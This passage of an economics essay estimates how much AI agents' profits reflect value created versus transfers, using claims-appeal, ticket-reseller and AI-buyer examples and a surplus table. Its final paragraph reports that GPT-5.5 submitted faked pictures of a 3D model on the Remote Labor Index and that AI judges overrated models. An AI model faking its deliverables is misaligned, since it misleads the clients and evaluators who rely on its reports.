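Different assumptions can easily reverse this result. Suppose that without the agent, the patients would have spent $2,000 worth of their time writing the appeals themselves, with the same success. The insurer would have had the same costs. The patients save $2,000 of time for a $1,500 fee, and total surplus rises by $1,500. Even if the patients would have given up, other people may benefit from an insurer that has to honour valid claims. If it has 10,000 customers, the agent creates value as long as they would each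 pay more than 13 cents a month for that reassurance, beyond the payouts they expect.

Much therefore depends on whether the claims are valid. One test is whether the insurer would still pay after seeing the complete medical record. If it would, the agent is probably enforcing a contract. If it pays only because the letters have worn its staff down, the money is a transfer. One could also have both sides write half as much, and ask independent reviewers whether the decisions had become less accurate. If accuracy hadn't fallen, $650 of the $1,300 was wasted.

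The ticket reseller buys 100 concert tickets for $50 each within seconds of their release and sells them for $80 each. It spends $2,000 on software and computing to get ahead of other buyers. Its customers value the tickets at $100 on average, so they gain $2,000 in total. Without the agent, 100 other fans would have bought the tickets for $50 each. These fans value them at $85 on average, so they lose $3,500 in total. The tickets go to people who value them $1,500 more in total, but the agent spends $2,000 to get them there.

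| Agent | Profit | Customers | Others | Total surplus | Value created per dollar of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | +$1,000 | +$3,000 | −$400 | +$3,600 | 3.6 |
| Claims negotiator, if patients would have given up | +$1,000 | +$4,500 | −$6,800 | −$1,300 | −1.3 |
| Ticket reseller | +$1,000 | +$2,000 | −$3,500 | −$500 | −0.5 |

The reseller would pass the test of telling buyers everything, because its customers know they are paying more than the original price and still want the tickets. The harm falls on fans who never deal with the agent, so to see it one has to consider what would happen without the agent. If all resellers' software ran at half the speed, the same agents would get the same tickets and nobody would be worse off. A reseller that found new owners for the tickets of people who had fallen ill would create some value, because without it some of those seats would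 stay empty.

### When the buyer is also an AI agent

Most of these estimates treat what customers pay as evidence of what they want, and that evidence is weaker when an AI agent buys for them. Hadfield and Koh compare instructing such an agent to writing a contract, because in both cases nobody can spell out in advance what they would want in every situation.

Suppose an agent sells 1,000 market reports to other people's AI agents for $10 each, and each report costs $4 to produce. Its profit is $6,000. If the buyers were people who knew what they were getting, we could assume they valued each report at $10 or more. When the buyers are AI agents, one has to ask their owners. A marketplace could pick one purchase in a hundred at random and offer the owner a choice between keeping the report and taking a cash amount. If the owners value a report at $6 on average, they lose $4,000 and total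 surplus is $2,000. If they value it at $3, they lose $7,000 and total surplus is −$1,000.

The problem is probably small for printer paper and larger for a flat or a job, where many things matter at once. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang (2025) in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. The clones can search unlimited candidates, but each represents its owner slightly inaccurately. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by using the clones.

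Mistakes by AI shoppers can also help people. Hadfield and Koh discuss another model, by Dai and Koh (2024), in which distorted choices push down market prices and consumers can gain overall despite their losses from the mistakes. For example, shoppers that put too much weight on price might force sellers to charge everyone less. Asking owners about individual purchases would miss this benefit, but comparing whole towns with and without AI shoppers might detect it.

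The created part of an agent's profit is harder still to estimate when AI agents sell mainly to each other. Ely and Szentes (2023) modelled an economy in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Hadfield and Koh report that if buyers can't tell good machines from ones that mostly multiply, the multiplying kind takes over and people end up consuming nothing. This is an extreme theoretical case, but it is a good reason to follow a chain of sales until it reaches a person.

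AI systems may overestimate what purchases are worth, though using them as judges would be convenient. According to 新智元, when the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges on the Remote Labor Index, the judges overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model, so an AI buyer that looked only at the pictures would have paid the full price.
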